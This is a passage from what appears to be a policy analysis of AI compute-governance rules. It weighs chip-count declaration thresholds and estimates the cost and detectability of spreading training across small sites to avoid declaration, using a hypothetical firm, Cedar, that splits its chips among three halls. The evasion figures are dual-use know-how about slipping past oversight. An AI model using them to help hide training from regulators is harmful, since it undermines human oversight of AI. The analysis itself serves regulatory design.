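The real numbers would be lower, because many chips are in installations below the threshold or well above it. Still, a system on the scale of the last row would be different in kind from the OPCW's, which covers about 5,500 facilities worldwide. A threshold of 16 may suit a treaty intended to stop most large-scale training, but it would be excessive for one under which states only had to declare where their largest computers were.

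The number of declarations doesn't show the full effect of lower thresholds, which also force anyone who wants to avoid declaration to divide the chips among smaller sites that train less efficiently. A small site also has less memory, which limits the size of the model it can hold. Rahman estimates that limiting undeclared sites to the memory of 16 H100s, as well as to their speed, would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations by about half.

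### What dispersal costs

People who favour counting by place can reply that dispersal matters little if it is too slow and expensive to be worthwhile. Rahman's simulation tests this in the most detail. In it, a developer keeps every site below 16 H100-equivalents, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second and is willing to train for two years. Under these assumptions, a dispersed run of 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much as training in one place.

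The extra cost of dispersing a run grows steeply with the run's size. In the simulation, the hardware for a dispersed run of 10²⁶ operations costs $3.8 billion. On the assumptions used for Cedar, about 1,600 H100s in one place could perform the same number of operations in two years. They would cost $80 million at the simulation's price of about $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking. The dispersed run would therefore cost dozens of times as much, and it would produce a worse model, about as good as one from a well-planned run in a single data centre with a fifth of the computing.

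Most of the loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data. In the simulated runs, the share of useful work falls from about 80 per cent with two sites to 15 per cent with several hundred, though other settings also differ between these runs. The loss is therefore a strong reason not to split training across thousands of tiny sites, but a weak reason not to split it across three large ones. Even if dispersal made Cedar's run take three times as long, it would finish 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

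These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The simulation relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, and it extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman checked it against Covenant-72B, a larger model, but the link speeds for that model are in doubt. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on and that every site finishes its work on time. Both assumptions favour the developer.

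Some companies might accept the drawbacks of spreading out training for reasons unrelated to regulation. Google's method lets the rest of a system keep working when one group of chips fails. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight separate groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a conventional system. Companies will probably adopt a technique that saves money at that scale, even if none of them wants to avoid a declaration.

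### What traces it leaves

Dispersed chips still use electricity, cost money and need staff. Each of Cedar's halls would draw about 5.2 megawatts before cooling. The halls are smaller than the sites that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find, but larger than those the researchers are unsure about. Satellite images and power records are therefore less dependable for finding three halls than for finding one campus.

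Chip purchases are a better clue. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, Cedar's chips would cost about $375 million. Rahman argues that spending on this scale by private companies in market economies is easy to detect. Spreading training over many places tends to increase the bill, because a less efficient run needs more chips. Kryś and colleagues maintain that export controls stay relevant to such training for the same reason.

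Technicians are another source of evidence. A network of several hundred sites needs many more of them than one data centre does, and any of them could report it. Rahman recommends rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. A network of three halls needs far fewer technicians, however, and Rahman expects reward programmes to work poorly against a government that runs the operation itself.

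Finding one hall would not necessarily stop the run, since methods such as Google's let the remaining groups continue. Inspectors would have to visit all the suspected halls at about the same time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the physical signs of the largest runs could become unreliable within a decade if dispersed training keeps improving.

Better detection would not fix the model clause. An official who traced all 12,000 chips to Cedar's three halls would find that Cedar had broken no reporting rule, unless the official could prove that it had split its chips to avoid one. If the law counted together all the chips a company controls, the official could use the same invoices to prove that Cedar had failed to file a required declaration.
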